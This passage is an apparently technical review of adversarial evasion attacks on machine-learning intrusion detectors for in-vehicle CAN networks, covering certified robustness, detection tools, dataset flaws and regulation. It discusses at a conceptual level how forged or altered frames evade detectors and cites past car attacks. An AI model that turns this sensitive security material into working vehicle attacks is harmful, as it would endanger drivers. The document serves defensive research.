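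Similar guarantees exist for neural networks. One approach limits how fast the model's score can change. If a frame's score is m above the alarm threshold, and the score can't change by more than L per unit of distance, no change smaller than m/L can stop the frame from raising an alarm. With m = 3 and L = 1.5, the guaranteed distance is 2, enough to cover a change of 1 in any three bytes (a distance of √3, or about 1.7).

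The guarantee can fail if the value used for L is too low. Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, found that earlier programs could certify outputs that were not robust, and that an attacker could exploit this. Some of these programs approximate L and can return a value that is too low. If the true L in the example were 3, the guaranteed distance should be 1, and the certificate would wrongly cover larger changes that can hide the frame. Tobler and colleagues wrote a certifier and proved that the program is correct.

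Applications to intrusion detection have so far focused on ordinary computer networks. Nowroozi, Taheri and colleagues, in *Verifying the robustness of machine learning based intrusion detection against adversarial perturbation*, use interval-bound propagation, which works like ART's interval analysis. Flood, Casadio and colleagues, in *Formally Verifying Robustness and Generalisation of Network Intrusion Detection Models*, also want verdicts to stay the same under natural variation in traffic. That goal would suit cars too, where a detector must cope with new drivers and roads. A version for CAN would need perturbation budgets in whole bytes or decoded signals. For detectors that read sequences, it would also have to track each forged frame through every window that contains it.

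### Unusual paths through the trees

Checking a frame against stored examples can take too long for a car. In *Real-Time Evasion Detection in Tree Ensemble Automotive Intrusion Detection Systems* (2025), Colaco and Nadjm-Tehrani present a faster tool, Maverick, that examines how a tree ensemble classifies each frame. In each tree, a series of threshold tests leads the frame to one end point, called a leaf, so an ensemble of 254 trees produces a list of 254 leaves for every frame. An altered frame may get a normal label through a combination of leaves that genuine frames rarely produce.

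OC-Score, which other researchers developed, uses the same idea. It compares a new frame's list with those of all correctly classified training frames and counts the positions where it differs from the closest match. Maverick instead trains an autoencoder on the stored lists. If the autoencoder can't accurately rebuild a new frame's list, the frame is probably altered.

| Recording | OC-Score: accuracy | OC-Score: time per frame | Maverick: accuracy | Maverick: time per frame |
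|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 Ford | 100% | 6,299 µs | 100% | 74 µs |
| 2021 Genesis G80 | 100% | 31,539 µs | 99.9% | 56 µs |

At full load, a high-speed CAN bus can carry a frame every 112 microseconds, so Maverick was fast enough but OC-Score was not. Both were timed on a laptop processor. On a car's chip more than about 1.5 times slower, Maverick would fall behind on a full bus, although a bus carrying 2,000 frames a second would allow 500 microseconds per frame.

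The paper describes Maverick as mathematically equivalent to OC-Score, but it proves only that two ways of measuring the distance to the closest stored list rank frames identically. Maverick measures the distance to the autoencoder's reconstruction, which need not match any stored list. The similar accuracy of Maverick and OC-Score is therefore an experimental result.

These comparisons depend heavily on the set-up. OC-Score, for example, scored 56% on the Ford recording in the 2024 study and 100% in the 2025 study. The 2024 detector had 25 trees and the 2025 one had 254, which gave OC-Score many more leaves to compare. The researchers also changed how they generated the altered frames, so the number of trees may not be the only reason for the higher score.

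The attacker in Maverick's tests used a surrogate of the intrusion detector to prepare frames but did not try to fool the autoencoder. An adaptive attacker would look for altered frames that also reach a common combination of leaves. The researchers name other weak points: someone could poison the stored lists, the autoencoder uses a fair amount of memory, and developers must retrain it whenever they retrain the detector or normal traffic changes.

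### More trees and slower attacks

The choice of model affects robustness. Extra trees did best overall in Hossain and Moriano's test, and CANdito, an LSTM autoencoder, did best in Longari and colleagues' test. Barletta and colleagues suggest choosing the number of trees so that attacks take longer. For a random forest with 91 trees, they estimated that an attack would take about 33 hours for all 92,270 altered frames. The line they fitted to their estimates implies that each additional tree adds about 1,240 seconds to that total, or 13 milliseconds per frame.

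More trees slow the attack because it queries the model many times for each frame, and every query has to pass through all the trees. The total time is the number of frames times the queries per frame times the time per query, and adding trees raises only the time per query. By the same fitted line, 182 trees would take about 65 hours, but an attacker could cancel the increase by using two computers, since each frame is a separate task. Few attackers would need as many as 92,270 frames.

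The time an attack takes is also a poor substitute for its success rate, which the study doesn't report. A forest that takes 33 hours to attack but misses every altered frame is less robust than one that takes an hour to attack and catches them all. Barletta and colleagues nonetheless recommend the random forest as the more robust choice.

The results for boosted trees suggest that the software affects the estimated time as much as the model does. With the same number of rounds, the estimated time for XGBoost was about four times that for the other boosted model, although both add up the outputs of trees. The number of rounds had no clear effect on the estimate for XGBoost, and most of the estimated time for both models was fixed. An attacker with a copy of the model could rewrite it to run faster.

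The extra trees make more work for the defender as well as the attacker. The detector has to evaluate them for every frame on the bus for as long as the car is in use, while the attacker does the extra work only once for each altered frame. An attacker with a surrogate model can avoid querying the detector altogether.

Slowing an attack still helps the defender somewhat if the attacker must query the detector in the car, because it leaves more time to notice the intrusion.

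### Changing what the detector reads

Preprocessing is meant to remove an alteration before the detector reads the frame. The simplest version reduces precision. If the car rounds every byte down to a multiple of 16, then 200 and 207 both become 192, and a change from one to the other has no effect. But 208 stays 208, so a change from 207 to 208 becomes a change of 16. If all byte values were equally likely, nearly two thirds of eight-byte frames would have at least one byte whose rounded value could be shifted by a change of 1. Rounding also hides any forged value that rounds to the same number as the genuine one.

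A denoising autoencoder rebuilds a clean version of each frame before the detector examines it, which can hide an attack. If the autoencoder replaces a forged speed with a plausible one, the detector sees a normal frame while the control units receive the forged one. Evaluators should therefore check that, with preprocessing, the detector still catches attacks that have no adversarial changes.

Feature selection removes some of a detector's inputs. In *Beyond vanilla*, Rajapaksha, Kalutarage and colleagues (2023) used statistical feature selection to make a CAN detector more efficient. In a doctoral thesis at Cardiff University, Althunayyan (2025) studied feature selection as a step towards a robust multi-stage detector. Removing a feature that attackers can easily alter stops them from using it to change the verdict.

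The drawback is that the detector then misses attacks visible only in that feature. Aliyu and colleagues' forest uses only the pattern of identifiers, so changes to a payload can't affect it, but it also can't detect a masquerade.

Leaving out the payload did not make the forest robust to changes in its remaining inputs either, and its accuracy fell to 17.9%. However, the researchers changed the statistics directly and did not check whether an attacker could produce the same changes by sending real frames. They leave it to later work to determine which changes CAN allows.

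### Combining a detector with other defences

A group at National Yang Ming Chiao Tung University in Taiwan has combined adversarial training, an ensemble and distance-based optimisation in one defence. In principle, adversarial training covers known kinds of alteration, and an ensemble forces an attacker to fool several models at once. The ensemble helps little if the same change fools every model, and altered messages did transfer to the five-model ensemble of Zenden and colleagues. Distance-based objectives generally train a model to keep the classes far apart, which could leave more room between a malicious frame and the decision boundary. To measure what each part contributes, an evaluator has to remove the parts one at a time and repeat the attacks on every version.

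Fixed rules take fewer resources to add. A timing rule can flag a frame that arrives too soon after the last one with the same identifier. A range rule can reject a wrong length, an unused identifier or a signal outside its physical limits. These rules also limit evasion, because an altered frame that breaks one sets off an alarm even if the learned detector passes it. Many of the impossible messages that Viti found in earlier retraining experiments would fail a range check.

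An attacker can also send messages that follow the rules. A masquerade keeps to the normal timing, and a forged speed of 60 km/h is within any valid range. The bit-counting rule in the Milan group's 2023 study failed completely on one identifier against an attacker with full knowledge. But the group tested that rule as a separate detector, so the result doesn't measure how much the rule would add to a learned detector.

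The two layers' separate results only set limits on their combined performance. Suppose the learned detector misses 70% of a set of altered frames and the rules miss 30% of the same set. If an alarm from either layer is enough, the combination misses between 0% and 30% of the frames, or 21% if the two kinds of miss are independent. But an attacker who knows about both layers would prepare frames to pass both, so the evaluator has to test the combination on such frames.

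Adding rules to a learned detector can also increase false alarms. If the detector flags 0.2% of benign frames and the rules flag 0.1%, a system that accepts an alarm from either layer flags between 0.2% and 0.3%. Requiring both layers to agree would reduce false alarms, but an attacker would then only have to evade one of them.

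## From recorded traffic to vehicles on the road

All the evasion experiments described so far used recorded traffic. Recordings let researchers repeat a test exactly without endangering anyone, but nothing in a recording responds to a forged frame. A result applies to a moving car only if an attacker could send the altered messages and those messages would still do harm. Whether it applies also depends on how closely the recording resembles the traffic the detector would monitor on the road.

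### Changing features and changing messages

A detector works on numbers that software calculates from a frame. In *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019) distinguish the problem space, which contains real objects such as programs or messages, from the feature space, which contains the numbers that describe them. A feature mapping φ converts an object z into its features x = φ(z).

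In the feature space, an attacker looks for a change δ to the features x that makes the model mislabel x + δ. In the problem space, the attacker needs a transformation T of the real object z such that the model mislabels the resulting features, φ(T(z)). Turning altered features back into an object, known as the inverse feature-mapping problem, can be hard because the features may match no real object, or may match several with different effects.

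The danger to a car depends on what the detector reads. Hossain and Moriano's classifiers read eight payload bytes. If the identifier and length stay fixed, any eight whole numbers from 0 to 255 specify exactly one frame, so altered inputs are easy to turn back into traffic. This is much harder with the random forest of Aliyu and colleagues, which reads statistics. Many different stretches of traffic share the same mean and spread, and some combinations of statistics match no traffic. The fall in that forest's accuracy therefore shows only the effect of altered features, which may not match any real traffic.

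Changing the real object can also alter features the attacker meant to leave alone, which Pierazzi and colleagues call side-effect features. For example, if a payload contains a checksum, a new signal value requires a new checksum, and a detector that reads raw bytes receives both changes.

The paper sorts the limits on a problem-space attack into four kinds. The last column of the table applies them to a car.

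| Constraint | Meaning | On a CAN bus |
|---|---|---|
| Available transformations | The changes that the attacker is able to make | The attacker can add frames or replace those of a silenced unit, but cannot edit a frame that a genuine unit has already sent |
| Preserved semantics | The altered object still does what the original did | The forged frame still has its intended effect on a control unit |
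| Plausibility | The object looks genuine to a person | An analyst who reads the log finds nothing odd |
| Robustness to preprocessing | The change survives steps outside the learned model | The frame passes checks on its length, range and checksum |

Preserved semantics is the hardest of these to establish, because no general procedure can decide whether two programs do the same thing. Pierazzi and colleagues therefore count two objects as equivalent if they give the same result in every one of a chosen set of tests. The claim of equivalence is only as strong as those tests. For a forged frame, a suitable test would observe how the receiving control unit behaves, which the CAN experiments did not do.

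Evasion can be practical even under strict constraints. Pierazzi and colleagues automatically altered malicious Android apps with code transplanted from other software, and designed the changes to preserve what each app did. On a dataset of 170,000 apps, they evaded both a well-known malware classifier and a hardened version of it, taking a few minutes on average to produce each altered app. But an attacker on a CAN bus has much less room to hide a change, because a classic CAN frame carries at most eight bytes of data, while a program can carry a large amount of extra code that does nothing.

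The same work argues that limiting the size of the feature change matters less in the problem space, because an attacker has no reason to care how much the features change if the object still works. A small perturbation budget in a CAN study can therefore exclude large changes that would leave an attack working, while allowing small changes that would break it.

Hossain and Moriano acknowledge this limitation and do not claim that their altered frames keep their meaning. Before training, Longari and colleagues discarded the bits that looked like counters or checksums. Their detectors therefore cannot flag a wrong checksum, but a control unit in a car might detect it and ignore the frame.

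### What happened to the altered signals

Longari and colleagues also examined whether the altered attacks still did what the attacker wanted. For six example sequences, they plotted the signal the genuine control unit would have sent, the original attack signal and the altered attack signal.

In three of the examples, the altered sequence evaded the detector completely and still achieved the attack's original goal, judging by the plots. Such sequences tended to stay fairly close to normal behaviour, so their effect on a car might have been modest.

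In the fourth case, the forged signal drifted back to almost exactly what the genuine unit would have sent. The detector had learned which signal values occur together in a frame, so the search for a lower anomaly score moved the forged value toward one consistent with the others. The detector passed the frames, but the result was nearly the same as no attack. The researchers found this several times, especially in attacks that gradually move one signal to a false value.

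The alterations failed in the other two examples. In one, the detector still caught several frames, and most of the frames it missed no longer had values close to those of the original attack. In the other, the search found no evasive frame anywhere in the sequence.

Six selected examples can't show how common each outcome is, and the published recall figures can't either, because recall counts every missed frame equally, whether or not it could still do harm. Suppose a detector catches 600 of 1,000 forged frames before alteration and 200 afterwards. Its recall falls from 60% to 20%, and it misses 400 more frames. If alteration has returned 150 of those to normal values, only 250 of the new misses help the attacker. The recall losses in the Milan experiments, which were largest for attackers with full knowledge, include an unknown number of missed frames that could no longer do harm.

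A signal's shape is also only indirect evidence of its effect. The researchers didn't know what most of the signals controlled, and could not judge the risk from the messages their attacks affected. Verma and colleagues, who did attack a real car, warn that a forged frame often produces no response even when the attacker has identified the right signal. But a forged value close to the genuine one could still matter if a control unit reacts to small differences.

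The speed of the bus constrains these attacks further, and Longari and colleagues found that their feasibility varied widely between types of message.

### Traffic that cannot react

Longari and colleagues say the most significant limitation of their study is the lack of a test vehicle. The rest of the traffic in a recording stays the same whatever the attacker sends, whereas control units in a car act on the forged values and change what they transmit. If a forged speed leads other units to adjust their own signals, the traffic may become more consistent with the forgery and the attack harder to detect, but if the units report a fault instead, detection may become easier. A test on recorded traffic could therefore make an attack look easier or harder to detect than it would be in a car.

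In public attacks on real cars, different vehicles have responded differently to similar forged messages. As Verma and colleagues recount, Miller and Valasek made a Toyota Prius brake by flooding its bus with forged collision prevention messages. A similar attack failed on a Jeep Cherokee because the brake controller responded to the contradictory messages by switching collision prevention off, which no one could have predicted from a recording of the Prius's traffic.

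Tests can move closer to a real vehicle in stages:

| Test | What can respond to an altered frame | What the test adds |
|---|---|---|
| Edited recording | The detector | An exactly repeatable comparison |
| Simulated bus with replayed traffic | The detector and the bus | Delays and competition for the line |
| Test bench with real control units | The units on the bench | Whether a unit accepts the frame and acts on it |
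| Vehicle on a dynamometer or closed track | The whole vehicle | The physical effect |

Jichici, Groza and Murvay, in *Integrating Adversary Models and Intrusion Detection Systems for In-Vehicle Networks in CANoe*, built a test of the second kind. They recorded traffic from a saloon car and an SUV, with about 20 minutes stationary and 20 minutes moving. They then simulated a network in CANoe, a program that carmakers use for this purpose. One simulated node replayed the recordings, another added forged frames and a third ran the detector. They injected nothing into the cars themselves, to avoid damaging them.

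Their detector compares each frame's payload and timing with labelled examples and gives the frame the label of the closest ones. In one replay test it caught 99.65% of the replayed frames and flagged 1% of the genuine ones. The messages in this test normally went out every hundredth of a second, so a 1% false-alarm rate would mean about one false alarm a second for a single identifier. The experiment did not include adversarial examples, but the same setup could test them under more realistic timing than an edited log allows.

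A simulated bus still lacks real control units. Jichici and colleagues left out attacks that depend on how a unit handles errors, because they had only its recorded messages and no model of its behaviour. Hardware-in-the-loop testing partly addresses this by connecting real control units to a simulation of the rest of the vehicle. For evasion, it could show whether a control unit still does what the attacker wants after the frame has changed, which the signal plots do not establish.

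### The quality of the recordings

#### Live and synthetic attacks

Researchers can attack a real vehicle and record the result, or they can record normal traffic and then edit attacks into it. The two methods distort a test of evasion in opposite ways.

Live attacks have to be safe and predictable, which tends to make them simple. Longari and colleagues suggest that this is why their detectors caught every unaltered attack in the Car Hacking recording but missed many of the synthetic ones in ReCAN. A score of 100% on simple attacks does not show that a detector can recognise subtle ones.

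Researchers can make synthetic attacks as subtle as they like, but nobody can check what those attacks would do to a car. The timing may also be wrong, because each frame added to a real bus can delay others, depending on priority. Verma and colleagues criticise the timing in a dataset from Eindhoven University of Technology because its makers inserted forged frames by hand and then adjusted the timestamps.

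Better recordings are scarce because staging a convincing attack takes expertise in both hacking and the particular vehicle, along with a dynamometer or a closed track. The attack can also permanently damage a control unit, and researchers who publish targeted attacks risk a lawsuit.

The shortage affects the whole field. Verma and colleagues cite a survey of 65 papers on anomaly detection for connected vehicles. Of those papers, 37 used simulated data and only four compared their method with a baseline. Verma and colleagues also complain that researchers develop detectors for subtle attacks and then test them on blatant ones, citing two of their own earlier papers as examples.

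#### Flaws in the most used recordings

Nobody was driving the car during the Car Hacking attacks, so a model trained on the separate recording of normal driving is tested on unfamiliar traffic even where there is no attack. Longari and colleagues avoided this mismatch by training on the untampered parts of the attack recordings. Their detectors therefore learned only how a parked car behaves, and the results are weak evidence of how they would perform during driving.

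The same recordings contain long silences after the last attack. One lasts 22 seconds and the other three about 3,000 seconds each, probably because the bus went into standby. A detector that measures timing would treat such a silence as highly unusual. Verma and colleagues recommend cutting the recordings off before the silence, but they still consider the dataset a poor choice even for testing a simple detector, because the car had no driver during recording and editing cannot change that.

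Their criticisms of two other recordings bear directly on the evasion experiments:

- **Survival** has only 60 to 90 seconds of attack-free traffic for each car, and its attacks disrupt the timing of the whole bus so much that a very simple detector can find them. Zenden and colleagues, Marchiori and Conti, and Viti all used it.
- **OTIDS** doesn't label its forged frames, and its documentation appears to give the wrong times for the attacks. Verma and colleagues advise against using it for most purposes. The experiments of Aliyu and colleagues and of Barletta and colleagues depend on it.

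Such short recordings provide little evidence of how often a detector raises false alarms. A detector that raised none in 90 seconds could still raise as many as 120 an hour, at 95% confidence.

#### What ROAD fixes and what it leaves open

Verma and colleagues created ROAD to address these problems. Its normal traffic covers a wide range of driving, including unusual events such as a door opening while the car is moving. The team ran the car on a dynamometer during every attack and recorded how the attack affected it. For example, a forged coolant temperature turned on a warning light, and contradictory wheel speeds made the accelerator pedal useless.

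ROAD's masquerade attacks are less certain, because the team simulated them by deleting genuine frames from recordings. The car had received every remaining frame in the same order, so the edited recordings are more faithful than purely synthetic ones. But the car had also received the deleted frames, so the recordings can't show what else would have happened if the genuine control unit had stopped sending them.

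The effects were also confirmed only for the original frames. When Hossain and Moriano altered a payload, they produced a frame that the car had never received. Whether that frame would have the same effect depends on the signal. The speedometer attack sends a speed byte of 255, the highest value. A change of up to 5 leaves it at 250 or more, so the speedometer would probably still show a false high speed. The state of the reverse lights is a single bit. Depending on that bit's position, a small change to its byte can flip it, and the altered frame would then report the true state of the lights.

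This matters because the reverse-light scenarios produced the most dramatic results in that study. If many of the altered frames no longer carried the false value, the models were right to classify them as normal. Anyone with ROAD's decoded signals could check this by counting the altered frames that still carry it.

ROAD also covers only one vehicle, an unnamed model from the mid-2010s. *AI-Enabled Hardware-in-the-Loop Validation for Automotive Cybersecurity*, a 2026 review, cautions that high detection performance on one dataset may not carry over to another vehicle, network design or set of operating conditions. Robustness may not carry over either, because a detector's margin against altered frames depends on how its car's normal traffic varies. An evaluator would have to measure that margin again for each model of car.

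### Detectors in production cars

Evasion research matters most for cars that rely on a learned detector, but it is hard to tell from public documents how many do. The clearest public description of intrusion detection in production software comes from AUTOSAR, an industry partnership that standardises software for control units.

In AUTOSAR's design, software modules throughout the car act as sensors. A module that detects something suspicious reports a "security event" to a program called the intrusion detection system manager. The manager stores the events and passes them through a series of filters. An event that passes every filter becomes a "qualified" security event, which the manager can store or pass on.

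The filters follow fixed rules that engineers configure. AUTOSAR's *Specification of Intrusion Detection System Manager* (2021) includes filters that block events in certain states of the vehicle, forward only every nth event, or combine several events into one. The 2024 version introduced severity levels for events. The manager filters reports but can't confirm that an intruder is present.

A firewall can be one of the sensors. ETAS (2023) describes an AUTOSAR firewall that checks incoming and outgoing traffic against rules. It can evaluate each packet on its own, take earlier packets into account, or inspect the contents of certain protocols. It can also apply different rules depending on the vehicle's state. It reports violations to the manager as standard security events.

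These standards describe a rule-based framework, but carmakers can connect other detectors to it. AUTOSAR lets a carmaker's own software report custom events, so a learned detector could act as another sensor. According to the automotive security supplier ESCRYPT, the standard covers only the "lowest common denominator", and carmakers should add more complex functions where the car has enough computing power. They also have to design the overall system themselves.

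Hossain and Moriano write that learned detectors are "increasingly deployed" to protect CAN traffic, but they name no production vehicle that has one. The standards leave the choice of detector to the manufacturer, so they don't show whether production vehicles use learned detectors either. It is therefore uncertain how much of the evasion research applies to cars now on the road.

#### What the filters mean for evasion

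If a car does have a learned detector, the filters that process its alarms affect whether an evasion succeeds. Suppose a filter forwards every tenth alarm as a report. An unaltered attack that triggers 1,000 alarms produces 100 reports. If alterations hide 99% of the forged frames, the detector still raises 10 alarms, and the filter forwards one report. If the detector raises only nine, the filter may forward none.

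The same filter reduces false alarms. The tree models in the ROAD experiment would produce about four a second on a busy bus, and the filter would cut this to one report every 2.5 seconds. Since sampling removes genuine and false alarms alike, an evaluator needs to test the detector and its filters together, with the settings the manufacturer would use.

#### The public record

None of the studies discussed so far reports anyone using adversarial examples to evade a detector in a production car. The best-known public attack on a car, the 2015 Jeep Cherokee attack, required the attackers to silence genuine messages and did not involve a learned detector.

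These studies were not searches for incidents, and even a thorough search that found none would be weak evidence that production detectors resist evasion. A successful evasion triggers no alarm for anyone to investigate, and manufacturers that discover one have reasons not to publish it. Attackers may also have had no reason to try evasion, if few cars have a learned detector or if other attacks are easier.

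### Regulations and standards

UN Regulation 155 is the main binding rule on vehicle cybersecurity, and it has applied to all new cars in the European Union since July 2024. It requires manufacturers to run a cybersecurity management system, assess the risks to each vehicle type and take measures against them. The measures must include ways to detect and prevent cyberattacks, and the manufacturer must test how well the measures work before the vehicle type can get approval.

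The regulation leaves the choice of technology open. Its annex lists detection as something manufacturers should consider for malicious messages on an internal network, but the regulation doesn't require a learned detector or prescribe a test for one. Manufacturers must also report their monitoring results, including information on new attacks, to the approval authority at least once a year. Those reports don't go to the public, which is another reason the public record may be incomplete.

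ISO/SAE 21434, an international standard from 2021, describes how to manage cybersecurity from a vehicle's design to the end of its life. Manufacturers often use it to organise the work that Regulation 155 requires. The standard recommends testing for unknown weaknesses and suggests methods such as penetration testing and fuzz testing. Fuzz testing sends a system large numbers of unexpected inputs but does not search for the worst case, so it is a poor substitute for an adversarial test.

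ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, covers the safety of AI in road vehicles, including hazards caused by inadequate output from an AI component and by faults in its development or hardware. It applies to safety-related systems, so its relevance to an intrusion detector depends on how the car responds to an alarm. A detector that only sends reports to the manufacturer may fall outside its scope, but one that can switch off a vehicle function is much more likely to be covered, because a false alarm could create a hazard.

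NIST's 2025 taxonomy of adversarial machine learning is the only one of these documents that treats evasion as a main subject. It describes adversarial training, randomised smoothing and formal verification as the main ways to reduce the risk, and discusses their limits. But it is voluntary guidance for AI in general and includes no test that a car has to pass.

None of the four documents specifically requires a manufacturer to test an intrusion detector with adversarial examples. Regulation 155 comes closest, because a manufacturer that relies on a learned detector as a security measure has to demonstrate that it works. An approval authority could reasonably ask how the detector performs against an attacker trying to evade it. But the regulation would also allow the manufacturer to answer with results on unaltered attacks, which would leave the weakness shown in these experiments untested.
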